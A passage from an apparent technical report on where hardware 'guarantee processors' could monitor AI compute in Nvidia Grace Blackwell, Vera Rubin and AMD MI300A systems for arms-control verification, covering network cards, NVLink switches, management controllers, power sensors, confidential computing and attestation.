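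Press accounts disagree about what a licensee receives. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion Bringing NVLink to Third Party CPUs and Accelerators* reports that Nvidia does not let other companies implement NVLink 5 themselves and instead supplies a finished chiplet for their accelerators. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* reports that companies can license the port designs and the protocol for atomic memory operations. Both may be right if the terms for accelerators differ from those for CPUs. Nvidia does not appear to have published the contracts.

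The program has since expanded. According to mashdigi's *NVIDIA explains that NVLink Fusion is not limited to NVIDIA products*, Nvidia said at a Hot Chips conference that licensees may also use the technology to connect chips from other makers. Nvidia has also announced that the inference chip maker d-Matrix will use NVLink Fusion for its Raptor accelerators. In each case, the partner's chip is a CPU or an accelerator. A relay would have to act as a GPU toward Grace and as a CPU toward Hopper, and Nvidia has not published any offer to license such a chip. It would have a commercial reason to refuse, since the relay could also reveal how its processors communicate.

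A custom CPU is the more promising version. Its designer could put a small, auditable guarantee processor between the CPU cores and the NVLink-C2C port, on the same die. All traffic from the CPU to the GPU would pass through it, without requiring a second link or a new chip on the module. The designer could also give it direct access to the shared page table and the GPU's translation requests. The guarantee processor would still have to interpret individual cache lines, and an inspector would have to trust both the CPU's maker and Nvidia's port design. Developing a server CPU also takes years and makes sense only for a company that wants to sell one anyway.

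HETEE suggests a smaller alternative. The custom chip could be a controller that runs the GPU driver and accepts signed jobs from the customer's CPU over PCIe. Jobs would again arrive in a single, orderly stream, and the controller could inspect each one before starting it. The lack of an Arm driver hampered HETEE's prototype, but Nvidia now supports its GPUs on Grace, an Arm CPU. However, the customer's CPU would lose its coherent link to the GPU, which is the main reason to buy a superchip.

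A licensed chip that merely sits beside Grace and Hopper would accomplish less. As a coherent participant, it could read the latest value of a line of shared memory, but it would not automatically detect which lines the GPU had read, and a program could change or erase data between two checks. It might also have no access to the HBM that programs reserve for the GPU alone, where PyTorch normally keeps a model's weights.

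Every version that controls the traffic requires help from Nvidia, and a relay requires the most. Nvidia would have to redesign the module, disclose the protocol and test its processors with another company's chip between them. If it were willing to do that, it could instead build an auditable guarantee processor into Grace or the GPU package, with fewer new parts and less delay. A relay would be better only if an inspector insisted on a physically separate chip from another manufacturer.

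### Why the MI300A has no equivalent position

AMD's MI300A has no CPU-to-GPU wires outside the package, so a relay cannot be inserted between the two. It also has no licensed port for another company's CPU, because its own CPU dies are already in the package. Alcorn notes in *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* that AMD belongs to the consortium behind UALink, an open rival to NVLink. But UALink connects accelerators to one another and would not expose the traffic between an APU's CPU and GPU dies.

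Zhu and colleagues concluded that if a chip combines a CPU with accelerators, the security controller would have to move inside the chip. It would control a configurable bridge between the CPU and the accelerators, much as HETEE's controller manages a PCIe switch. They did not build this version. On an MI300A, the bridge would have to be part of the I/O dies, so only AMD could add it.

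## Interfaces that still leave the superchip: network, NVLink and management ports

If a guarantee processor cannot go between the CPU and the GPU, it can still go at the edge of the machine that contains them. Nvidia's rack systems hold superchips in compute trays, which are flat servers that slide into a rack. Each GB200 or GB300 tray has two superchips, with a total of two Grace CPUs and four GPUs. An NVL72 rack, named for its 72 GPUs, has eighteen of these trays and nine trays of NVLink switches. Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps this layout.

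### Every way into a tray

The figures below come from Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the GB200 rack, its GB300 counterpart, *System Hardware & Components*, and the specifications of the *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*. Network speeds in Gb/s are for one direction. Totals are for both directions combined, as in Nvidia's NVLink figures.

| Interface | GB200 tray | GB300 tray | Vera Rubin tray |
|---|---|---|---|
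| NVLink | 7.2 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s |
| Network cards for the GPUs | 4 × 400 Gb/s = 0.4 TB/s | 4 × 800 Gb/s = 0.8 TB/s | 8 × 800 Gb/s = 1.6 TB/s |
| BlueField DPU | 2 × 400 Gb/s = 0.2 TB/s | 1 × 400 Gb/s = 0.1 TB/s | 1 × 800 Gb/s = 0.2 TB/s |
| Management | 3 ports, 1 Gb/s each | 3 ports, about 1 Gb/s each | Management controller port |

NVLink has nine times the bandwidth of the network cards on a Vera Rubin tray, and 18 times their bandwidth on a GB200 tray. PCIe connects the superchips to the cards and drives, but it ends inside the tray.

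The slow interfaces are easy to overlook. Lenovo lists a USB 3.0 port, a display connector and a micro-USB management port on its GB300 tray, along with drives that staff can swap while the machine runs. Nvidia's *Node Configurations* lists eight 4 TB data drives per GB300 tray, so someone could bring in 32 TB by hand. Speed hardly matters for data that has to arrive only once. The 140 GB of weights in Llama 3 70B would take about 19 minutes over a 1 Gb/s port and about five minutes over USB.

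Nvidia's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* counts six networks in a GB200 installation. One leads to storage and the outside world, one connects the GPUs' network cards to other racks, and the other four are for management. Of those four, the network that reaches each tray's operating system directly is usually optional, and engineers use it mainly for debugging. An operator could give it up and lose almost nothing, but an inspector would still have to check that nobody had reconnected it.

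### How the network card reaches the GPU

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA to data that arrives over a network. Nvidia (2025) describes GPUDirect RDMA, its version for GPU memory, as a direct path between the GPU and another device over PCIe. That path can still run through the CPU chip, which may forward the data in hardware. What a monitor can record depends on this wiring, which changes from one hardware generation to the next.

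The DGX GB200 tray has ConnectX-7 cards. Their data apparently reaches the GPU through Grace and NVLink-C2C, since Nvidia says that a benefit of the newer card is that it saves NVLink-C2C bandwidth.

That newer card, ConnectX-8, has its own link to the GPU. Grace supports only PCIe Gen 5, which according to Nvidia's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* limits a card to 400 Gb/s. On some Grace Blackwell systems, sixteen PCIe Gen 6 lanes therefore run straight from the card to the GPU and carry the full 800 Gb/s. The card appears to the computer as two devices, an ordinary network card in the CPU's PCIe tree and a function called Data Direct in the GPU's. Nvidia's *Platform Software and Configuration* adds that Grace lacks the PCIe translation service that such transfers normally need, so Nvidia built Data Direct to work without it.

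Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* includes a sample listing from a GB300 tray that shows four network cards, each with one GPU and one solid-state drive. Burstein's *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (2025) describes the card's 48-lane PCIe switch, which divides bandwidth among the network, GPU, CPU and drive. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ConnectX-8 Is A SuperNIC Designed For Blackwell Systems With PCIe G6* gives the split as 16 Gen 5 lanes to Grace, 16 Gen 6 lanes to the GPU and 4 Gen 5 lanes to the drive. Some trays may not follow this layout, so an inspector would have to check the actual board. Lenovo Press, for example, describes an 800 Gb/s card that gets its bandwidth from two Gen 5 connections of 16 lanes each.

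Vera Rubin may have gone back to the route through the CPU. Its CPU supports PCIe Gen 6, so the original reason for a separate link is gone. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 4*, an unofficial Korean analysis, describes both of a GPU's ConnectX-9 chips as connected to the Vera CPU. Nvidia does not appear to have published a board diagram that settles the question, but its bandwidth figures also suggest this route. The two chips together receive 1.6 Tb/s, or 200 GB/s, for each GPU. Nvidia lists the Rubin GPU's PCIe bandwidth as 256 GB/s in both directions combined, or 128 GB/s each way. That is too little for all the network traffic, while NVLink-C2C has more than enough bandwidth for it.

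On GB300, a monitor in the card can record exactly what the network writes into HBM. On GB200, and probably on Vera Rubin, it can record only what enters the tray, and software on the CPU may change the data before the GPU uses it. A relay on NVLink-C2C would miss most of what the network sends to the GPU on GB300, because that data takes the direct link.

### A guarantee processor in the network card

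The GPUs' network cards carry the traffic between racks, called scale-out traffic. In a large training run, this includes gradients, intermediate results and sometimes whole sets of weights. A guarantee processor in each card could add Petrie and Aarne's table of operation counts to outgoing data and merge the tables in incoming data. It could also refuse connections to machines outside an approved group. It would not receive kernel launches, because those go from the CPU to the GPU.

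Checking traffic is much easier on a network port than on a coherent link. At 800 Gb/s, a full 4 KB packet arrives every 41 nanoseconds, about 150 times the interval between cache lines on NVLink-C2C. Each packet also has a header that identifies its connection, and an RDMA transfer includes the destination memory address. Burstein puts a network round trip at 5 to 10 microseconds, so a check that adds 100 nanoseconds would lengthen it by 1 to 2 percent.

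Blocking network traffic is also safer than blocking coherent memory traffic. If a relay withholds a cache line, the CPU and GPU may freeze. Network software is built to handle lost and late packets, so a blocked transfer stalls the job or ends it with an error while the operating system keeps running.

The processors already in these cards could handle only part of the work. ConnectX-8 has 16 small RISC-V cores, which Nvidia intends for congestion-control algorithms. With new firmware, they might check headers and merge tables, but they have far less than the 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power that Petrie and Aarne want for recomputing samples of the GPU's work.

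A monitor in the card could also catch network transfers that monitoring software on the CPU could miss. Since version 2.28, Nvidia's NCCL, the library that AI programs use for communication between GPUs, has let GPU kernels start network transfers themselves, but those transfers still have to go through the card.

The card could do more than watch the network, because it can read the GPU's memory by DMA. A spot check would go roughly as follows:

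1. The driver on the CPU registers a region of HBM with the card, which gives the card the region's addresses and permission to use them.
2. The guarantee processor picks addresses in that region at random.
3. The card sends read requests over PCIe, and the GPU returns the contents.
4. The guarantee processor hashes the contents or compares them with what the developer has declared.

HBM also holds the kernel code, so these reads could recover some of what a monitor on the host link would have recorded. A direct link to the GPU also gives an attacker fewer places to fake the results. Step 1 is the weak point, because the driver is part of the software under inspection and could register only harmless regions.

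A full snapshot of a GB300 GPU's 288 GB of HBM would take 2.25 seconds at 128 GB/s if the link were otherwise idle. If the GPU were also sending 100 GB/s to the network, only 28 GB/s would remain and the snapshot would take about ten seconds. Small random reads are more practical, since 1 GB/s of them would use less than 1 percent of the link.

### Amazon's cards and Nvidia's BlueField

Amazon already uses the network card as a security boundary. In its Nitro system, a separate card takes over sensitive tasks from the server's main processor and isolates customers' virtual machines from one another. Petrie and Aarne also report that Amazon puts its own network cards into NVL72 systems, which is the best evidence that another company's card can work in Nvidia's racks.

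Amazon, however, is unusual in that it designs the cards, buys the racks and runs the data centers. An independent card maker would need customers willing to replace equipment that already works. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be expensive because the big cloud companies have their own protocols and hardware for managing networks. On GB300, a substitute for ConnectX-8 would also have to reproduce its PCIe switch and the Data Direct function. A simpler card could connect through Grace, but at half the speed.

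Besides the network cards for its GPUs, each tray has at least one BlueField data processing unit. It handles storage, management and customer traffic, so datasets, stored weights, prompts and answers normally pass through it. Nvidia's GB300 design uses a mode in which all network traffic through this card to the host first goes through a virtual switch controlled by the card's Arm cores. BlueField can also present remote storage to the host as if it were a local drive. If the operator removed the physical drives and closed the other ports, every network connection into the tray would go through either a GPU network card or a BlueField.

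BlueField-4, the version in Vera Rubin, is powerful enough to host a fairly capable guarantee processor.

| | BlueField-3 | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| CPU cores | 16 | 64 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 75 GB/s | 250 GB/s |

At full speed, 100 GB/s arrives from the network. BlueField-4 has enough memory bandwidth to store that data and read it back once for inspection, which takes 200 GB/s. Doing this for traffic in both directions would take 400 GB/s, more than the card has, so it would have to inspect a sample or work on the data as it passes.

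BlueField-4 also has Nvidia's Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture (ASTRA), which makes the card a single control point from which a data center can set up a tray and isolate it from other customers. ASTRA keeps the control, data and management functions separate from the customer's work, even when the customer has the whole machine and runs their own operating system. A guarantee processor needs this kind of independence from the host.

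But ASTRA protects the data center's operator from its customers and gives the operator control, while in arms control the operator is the party under inspection. Nvidia also doesn't describe any function that checks what the GPUs compute. To turn ASTRA into a guarantee processor, Nvidia would have to let an outside group approve the card's software and prevent the operator from replacing that software. This would add little to the cost of a rack because the hardware is already in every Vera Rubin tray. Inspectors would still have to trust a closed Nvidia chip, though, and a separate processor is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

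### Watching 72 GPUs from the NVLink switches

NVLink is the scale-up network that joins the GPUs within a rack. Its wires leave the back of each tray and run through a copper cable backplane to the switch trays. Every GB300 GPU has 18 NVLink connections, each to a different switch chip. Vera Rubin has 36 switch chips, four in each switch tray.

Each chip therefore receives only part of a GPU's traffic. A GPU has to spread large transfers over many links to use all its bandwidth, so a monitor in a single chip would get scattered fragments of a matrix. A complete record requires monitors in all 36 chips and a way to reassemble the data they collect.

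Such a record would be informative because different ways of dividing a model among GPUs leave different patterns. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens go back and forth between the GPUs that hold different experts. If several GPUs share each layer, they combine their partial results after it. A monitor could probably estimate the number of layers, count the passes and tell training from inference. The record would contain nothing about a job that stays on one GPU, and it would normally include neither kernel code nor commands from the CPU.

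Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists 260 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 28.8 TB/s of network bandwidth for a Vera Rubin rack. The NVLink bandwidth equals that of 289 Grace Hopper NVLink-C2C links. At full bandwidth, if the monitors kept one byte in 10,000 of the NVLink traffic, they would still collect 26 GB/s.

Separate relay chips could sit between the GPUs and the switches, but each would have to receive and resend every bit that passes through it. On a GB300 rack with 130 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, that would use about 1.4 kW even if the relays were as efficient as NVLink-C2C, which only has to cross a few centimeters of board. At five times the energy per bit, the relays would use nearly 7 kW, or about 5 percent of the rack's maximum of 142 kW. A monitor inside the switch chip would avoid the extra hop, but only Nvidia can put it there.

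Another complication is that the switches do arithmetic. After a training step, all the GPUs need the sum of their gradients. When they work it out among themselves by passing partial sums around a ring, each of n GPUs sends

2 × (n − 1) ÷ n

times the size of the gradients, or almost two full copies for 72 GPUs. With Nvidia's SHARP protocol, each GPU sends one copy, the switches add them up, and each GPU gets the total back. This is consistent with Nvidia's claim that SHARP reduces such traffic by up to half.

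With SHARP on, an NVLink switch adds up data from several GPUs and sends out a sum that no GPU sent. A monitor that compares fingerprints of sent and received data would find no match unless it repeated the addition. The same job can produce nearly twice as much traffic with SHARP off as with it on, so traffic volume is a poor measure of work. InfiniBand switches between racks can also do these sums. Petrie and Aarne conclude that switches with this feature would need their own guarantee processors if the traffic is encrypted. At 14.4 trillion operations per second each, the nine switch trays add about 0.01 percent to the rack's 8-bit training speed, so their arithmetic hardly matters for counting operations.

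The switch tray's control software is an easier position for a secure processor. Each tray has its own CPU, and the CPUs in one or more trays run the programs that manage the NVLink network. Vera Rubin's switches report detailed statistics on every link, so a monitor could learn how busy each one is without handling any of the data. Someone with authority over the management software might divide the 72 GPUs into smaller groups that cannot reach each other. Disconnecting one switch tray would have little effect, because Nvidia designed the rack to reroute traffic and keep running without it.

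### The management module and power sensors

The easiest part to replace is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which handles no model data. Every tray has one, a small computer that turns the tray on and off, reads its sensors and updates its firmware. Many newer servers put the BMC on a plug-in card that follows the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard, so operators can replace the card without replacing the board. According to Petrie and Aarne, the NVL72 version is slightly smaller than the standard card but has the same electrical interfaces.

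A guarantee processor on this card could read the tray's power sensors and shut the tray down. It might also read HBM over PCIe. It would not slow any job, and an outside company could build it to a published standard with much less help from Nvidia than a network card requires. But a dishonest operator could feed it false readings, since the real data takes another route.

A monitor in the shape of a drive could also fit in an empty drive slot. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* trays take up to eight data drives, while Nvidia's own GB200 trays have four. The monitor could use the slot's four PCIe lanes, which carry about 16 GB/s each way. At that rate, if the GPU allowed it, the monitor could read the 192 GB of HBM on a GB200 GPU in 12 seconds. Like the management card, it could miss anything that happens between reads.

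An inspector can learn more from power readings than whether the machine is on. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange data together, so their power use rises and falls at the same time. A sensor on the tray's power supply could measure these swings and perhaps count the training steps.

Vera Rubin makes the rhythm in power draw harder to detect. Its racks store about six times as much energy as those of the previous generation and use it to absorb sudden changes in demand. Other controls slow these changes and keep power between an upper and a lower limit, and software can add or move work to stop power from dropping too far. Nvidia does this to protect the electricity supply, but it also means that a sensor at the rack's inlet would record much less variation. To recover the pattern, the sensor would have to sit between the energy storage and the GPU,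 inside the rack and perhaps on the board.

Smoothing cannot hide a rack's total energy use over a month, but converting that energy into an operation count requires knowing the number format. A Rubin GPU's rated training speed is 4 quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit numbers, so two racks that used the same energy could differ almost ninefold in the operations they performed.

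### The smallest unit that network cards can guard

If an inspector puts guarantee processors in the network and BlueField cards of one tray and seals its other ports, the operator can still get forbidden weights into that tray over NVLink. The operator loads the weights into a different tray, and a GPU there writes them into the HBM of a GPU in the monitored tray, without the monitored cards recording anything. The same method works within a tray if only one superchip's cards have guarantee processors.

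An interlock in the network cards is complete only if it covers every card that serves the same NVLink domain, the set of GPUs that NVLink joins. In an NVL72 rack, the domain contains all 72 GPUs. A Vera Rubin rack has 144 ConnectX-9 chips and 18 BlueField-4 cards, and each of these 162 devices would need a guarantee processor. The enclosure would also have to cover all the NVLink cables. Nvidia also describes a GB200 arrangement with two racks of 36 GPUs each. If NVLink joins those racks, the interlock would have to cover both.

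Systems with fewer GPUs are much easier to enclose. The comparison system in Nvidia's datasheet is a node with four Grace Hopper superchips and 200 Gb/s of network bandwidth for each GPU. The four APUs in an El Capitan node connect over Infinity Fabric, which stays inside the node. Vera Rubin also comes in an NVL4 version with two CPUs and four GPUs.

| System | GPUs or APUs in the unit | Memory inside | Network traffic each way |
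|---|---|---|---|
| MI300A node in El Capitan | 4 | 0.5 TB | 100 GB/s |
| Grace Hopper node | 4 | up to 2.3 TB | 100 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL4 | 4 | 2.5 TB | 400 GB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | about 38 TB | 7.2 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 75 TB | 14.4 TB/s |

The last column leaves out BlueField and storage traffic. The four network cards in an El Capitan node run at 200 Gb/s each, half of what their PCIe links can carry. On such a node, the monitor would also have to handle 8 GB/s of storage traffic each way.

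Size matters because a whole rack can train a large model by itself. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has a rated training speed of 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it would need

10²⁵ ÷ (1.26 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7.9 million seconds,

or 92 days. With 4-bit numbers, it would need 46. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of the rated speed the two figures become about eight and four months.

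The rack would not need the network during that time. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, which take up 67 TB at 4 bytes each. Eight 4 TB drives in each of 18 trays, as in Nvidia's GB300 design, hold 576 TB. A monitor in the network cards would record a large delivery of data, then months without traffic, and finally a trained model leaving the rack. The monitor could block the transfer, but the operator could still use the model inside the rack.

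Petrie and Aarne's counting scheme can still work with such large units. The table would have one entry per rack instead of one per GPU, so for a million GPUs it would shrink from 30 MB to about 0.4 MB. Each card could use the clock to calculate an upper limit for its rack's entry, assuming all 72 GPUs had run at full speed since the last reset. This avoids the need to trust the GPUs' own counters.

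However, the scheme resets a count to zero after a power cycle, while drives keep their data without power. A rack with local drives could save a half-trained model, restart and continue training with the count back at zero. To prevent this, the operator would have to do without those drives, erase them under supervision or keep them outside the unit, where the cards would record every read. A rack that had served customers for a year without a reset would also have a count far above 10²⁵, even if it had never trained anything.

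These drawbacks are tolerable for the largest training runs. Nvidia estimates that training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take 16,000 Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs would fill 222 racks, which would have to exchange data through their network cards throughout the run. The cards could determine which racks took part and for how long, and could stop the run by cutting the racks off from one another.

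Limits on smaller runs would be easier to enforce on four-GPU nodes. One NVL4 node would need about four and a half years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ 8-bit operations, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to connect several nodes over the network. But customers buy NVL72 racks because large models run faster when all 72 GPUs can exchange data over NVLink. A rule that favored smaller nodes would move much of that traffic onto the slower network and reduce performance.

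## Encrypted links and attestation

A monitor on PCIe, on NVLink-C2C or in a network card is of little use if it cannot read the data passing through it. Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts that data on its way into the GPU, so cloud customers can keep their models and prompts secret from the company that runs the machine. The same mode produces attestation, a signed statement of which device and firmware are running. The GPU itself might therefore provide some of the proof that a guarantee processor should provide, without added hardware.

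### Confidential computing on a PCIe server

The GPU needs a CPU that can create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the operator doesn't have. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel CPU with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV).

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how an H100 joins such a virtual machine, using Nvidia's patents, its partly open driver and their own experiments:

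1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. This key and the permanent start-up code on the die are the root of trust, the part that everything else relies on.
2. At power-on, small security controllers on the die start one after another. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on their firmware and refuses to run unsigned versions.
3. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, carries out a key exchange with the GPU. Both sides end up with the same secret without sending it over PCIe. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different engines and directions.
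4. Verification software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs it with a key derived from its burned-in secret and its firmware.
5. The software checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate, and compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU accept work, and a model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights.

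After that, code and data travel through a bounce buffer. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared region that anyone on the host can read. The GPU fetches it by DMA, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected part of HBM. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this part can take up about 90 percent of the GPU's memory. Its contents are in plaintext, but the hardware blocks the host from reading them. Nvidia considers this sufficient because an attacker would have to open the chip package to reach the HBM.

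The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It encrypts each 16-byte block P of a message by combining it with a pseudorandom block:

C = P ⊕ AES(K, IV, n)

Here K is the key, IV is a number that changes with every message, and n counts the blocks within the message. Both ends track the IV, so the receiver rejects an old message that an attacker resends. An authentication tag reveals any change to the contents. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so anyone tapping the link can still measure how much data crosses it and when.

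Bounce buffers are a poor fit for a superchip because they require a copy of everything the GPU uses, and NVLink-C2C is designed to avoid such copies. A newer PCIe method avoids the copy. After a device proves its identity, the CPU lets it access the virtual machine's private memory directly, and the hardware at both ends encrypts the link. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's driver 590 still used only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

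### What it costs

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for an HGX B300 server with Intel CPUs running a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 8 bits per weight, the model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the results should include encrypted NVLink traffic. The table shows how much confidential computing reduced the server's throughput for four of the seven loads Nvidia tested.

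| Simultaneous requests | Prompts of 1,024 tokens | Prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of its 14 results reach that level, and the average is about 96 percent. Much of the loss comes from the extra steps needed to start each piece of work securely. These steps matter less when each piece is large, which probably explains why long prompts did better on average.

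These are the vendor's own figures for a model that stays in HBM. Performance would depend much more on encrypted transfer speed if the system constantly fetched weights or KV cache from CPU memory. Nvidia promises "near-native performance" for Vera Rubin, but does not appear to have published measurements with NVLink-C2C encryption on.

### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

Nvidia introduced the mode with Hopper, at first for one GPU per virtual machine. It later added a version called Protected PCIe for all eight GPUs in an air-cooled HGX server. In that version, the GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CPU but, for performance reasons, send data to one another over NVLink in plaintext, so a monitor in the NVLink switches could still read that data.

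Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur described virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but release notes from the same month listed software support for only one (Nvidia, 2025). According to Nvidia's later post on the B300 tests, HGX B200 and B300 systems now support up to eight.

For Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia claims encryption on NVLink-C2C, NVLink and PCIe, with a single protected environment for all 72 GPUs and their CPUs.

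| System | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| HGX Hopper | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Plaintext |
| HGX Blackwell | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs |
| Grace Hopper, Grace Blackwell | No documented encryption | No documented support |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, according to Nvidia | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |

### The gap at Grace

Grace Blackwell's CPU, Grace, lacks Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the counterpart to TDX and SEV, so it has no confidential virtual machine for the GPU to join. Nvidia's comparison of its two server CPUs marks confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia fixed Grace's design before Arm had fully ratified CCA and did not want to delay the chip.

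Other statements are less clear. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises Nvidia confidential computing for both HGX B300 and GB300 NVL72, but it attributes the CPU's part of the protection to Intel TDX or AMD SEV. GB300 has neither, so the description fits only the HGX system. In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user learned that the small GB10 chip lacks the feature and asked whether every Grace Blackwell product does too. The reply was that the limitation is specific to GB10, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own table.

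A list by Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential computing software, may explain the contradiction. It marks support for GB200 and GB300 NVL72 as "expected", in a mode called Confidential Bare Metal. A customer would rent the whole machine without a confidential virtual machine, and would have to build and secure all the software on it, including the operating system. Nvidia does not appear to have published the details, including whether this mode would encrypt NVLink-C2C.

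The evidence suggests that the GPUs in GB200 and GB300 have the necessary circuits, but that no supported configuration gives a customer the hardware isolation available on an HGX server. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list only systems with Intel or AMD CPUs. Super Protocol lists Vera Rubin as "expected", so probably no one has independently tested Nvidia's claims about it yet.

AMD does not appear to document a confidential computing mode that covers both the CPU and GPU in the MI300A. The CPU cores use the same Zen 4 design as the EPYC server CPUs on which Gu and colleagues ran SEV, but AMD may not have enabled SEV in the MI300A or extended it to the GPU. AMD has also published a method for admitting separate PCIe devices to a confidential virtual machine, but the MI300A has no PCIe link between its CPU and GPU. It would need rules about which parts of the shared HBM each processor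 may access, and an attestation report covering the entire package.

### A monitor that sees only ciphertext

Nertney and Mandakolathur say one goal of the mode is that an interposer, a device inserted into a bus such as PCIe, should reveal nothing about the data or code. A guarantee processor on the host link would also be an interposer. The encryption works the same way against an inspector's relay as against a spy's, and authentication would fail if the relay changed a message.

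A monitor could still measure the volume and timing of encrypted traffic. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on a single H100, 60 GB of weights cross PCIe for every token, so the monitor could count the passes and estimate the model's size. It could not distinguish Llama from another model of the same size or from a version fine-tuned for a forbidden purpose. If the model fits in HBM, there is little to measure after the weights have loaded. An operator could also disguise the pattern by sending meaningless data.

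Nvidia's implementation reveals slightly more than that. When Gu and colleagues examined messages between the driver and a controller on the H100, they found the commands encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata readable. The commands that erase GPU memory are signed but not encrypted. Reading them could help a guarantee processor check that the operator has cleared the accelerator, which is a condition for treating the accelerator as a black box. But Gu and colleagues reported these leaks to Nvidia as security flaws and recommended fixing them, so a monitor should not rely on them.

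Confidential computing also limits what a secure processor could read from other positions. Nvidia's release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, so a network card can't spot-check HBM. The management controller can read only basic information about the GPU's health. Petrie and Aarne considered using the GPU's performance counters to count operations, but Nvidia disables them because they could reveal what a customer is running.

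An agreement could require operators to leave the encrypted mode off. A monitor on the wire could easily verify this, since it would receive readable data. But the operator would lose protection against spies and dishonest staff, and might lose customers in medicine or finance who need that protection. Governments would also be asking companies to expose trade secrets that the guarantee processor is supposed to protect.

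### Giving the processor access to the plaintext

A guarantee processor could be one end of the encrypted session. Like the controller in HETEE, it would run the GPU driver and start the jobs itself. It would also negotiate the keys with the GPU, so it would have the code, weights and commands in plaintext.

This looks feasible on a PCIe server. The documented checks prove the GPU's identity to the virtual machine, and the GPU seems to make no check that would exclude a different host. But Nvidia supports the mode only on certain Intel and AMD CPUs, which are much harder to audit than the simple open processor that Petrie and Aarne want. The guarantee processor would also hold every secret that enters the GPU, so operators would have good reason to inspect its design themselves.

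On Vera Rubin, the relay would need one encrypted session with the CPU and another with the GPU. It cannot pose as either chip because it has neither chip's secret key, so Nvidia would have to make both chips accept the relay's own certificate. The encryption would add only a few percent to the computing load. Nvidia does not appear to have published how the two chips agree on their keys.

Alternatively, the operator could leave the session between the CPU and GPU intact and give the guarantee processor a copy of the session keys. The processor would need all the keys for the traffic it checks, and new ones whenever the driver replaced them. AES-GCM uses the same key for encryption and decryption, so a processor that can read messages can also forge them. If a dishonest operator supplied a false key, the authentication tag would normally expose it, but cryptographers have shown that a sender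 can construct messages that pass AES-GCM's check under two different keys.

The new PCIe method offers a more orderly way to do this. A guarantee processor on a PCIe card could attest its identity, and the virtual machine could then admit it as a trusted device and let it read private CPU memory by DMA. On Vera Rubin, such a card might read data on the CPU's side of NVLink-C2C without touching the link. However, the inspected company controls the virtual machine, which decides which devices to admit. The card could also miss anything that changed between two reads. Making the card mandatory would require the GPU to refuse work until the card was present, and only Nvidia could add that rule.

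### Relying on attestation instead

The cheapest option is to omit the separate processor and trust the attestation reports. Every GPU with confidential computing can already produce them, and they require no access to the data.

An attestation report proves that it comes from a genuine Nvidia GPU with the listed firmware and settings. Because the hardware prevents firmware changes between resets, the report also proves that the firmware hasn't changed since the last reset. It doesn't list the programs that the GPU has run or count their operations. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. The report would be the same whether the GPU then served customers or trained a forbidden model.

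A development mode re-enables the performance counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. So a guarantee processor can't get both a valid report and an operation count from the same session.

Software could fill much of this gap. The parties could agree on a program that logs every kernel launch and include it in the confidential virtual machine. The CPU measures the virtual machine at startup, so a verifier could confirm that it contains the agreed program, and the operator's host software could not tamper with the program. The program would have access to the commands and data before encryption. Nvidia says that attestation on Vera Rubin will also cover the running workload, which could make this work across an entire rack, including everything that crosses NVLink-C2C.

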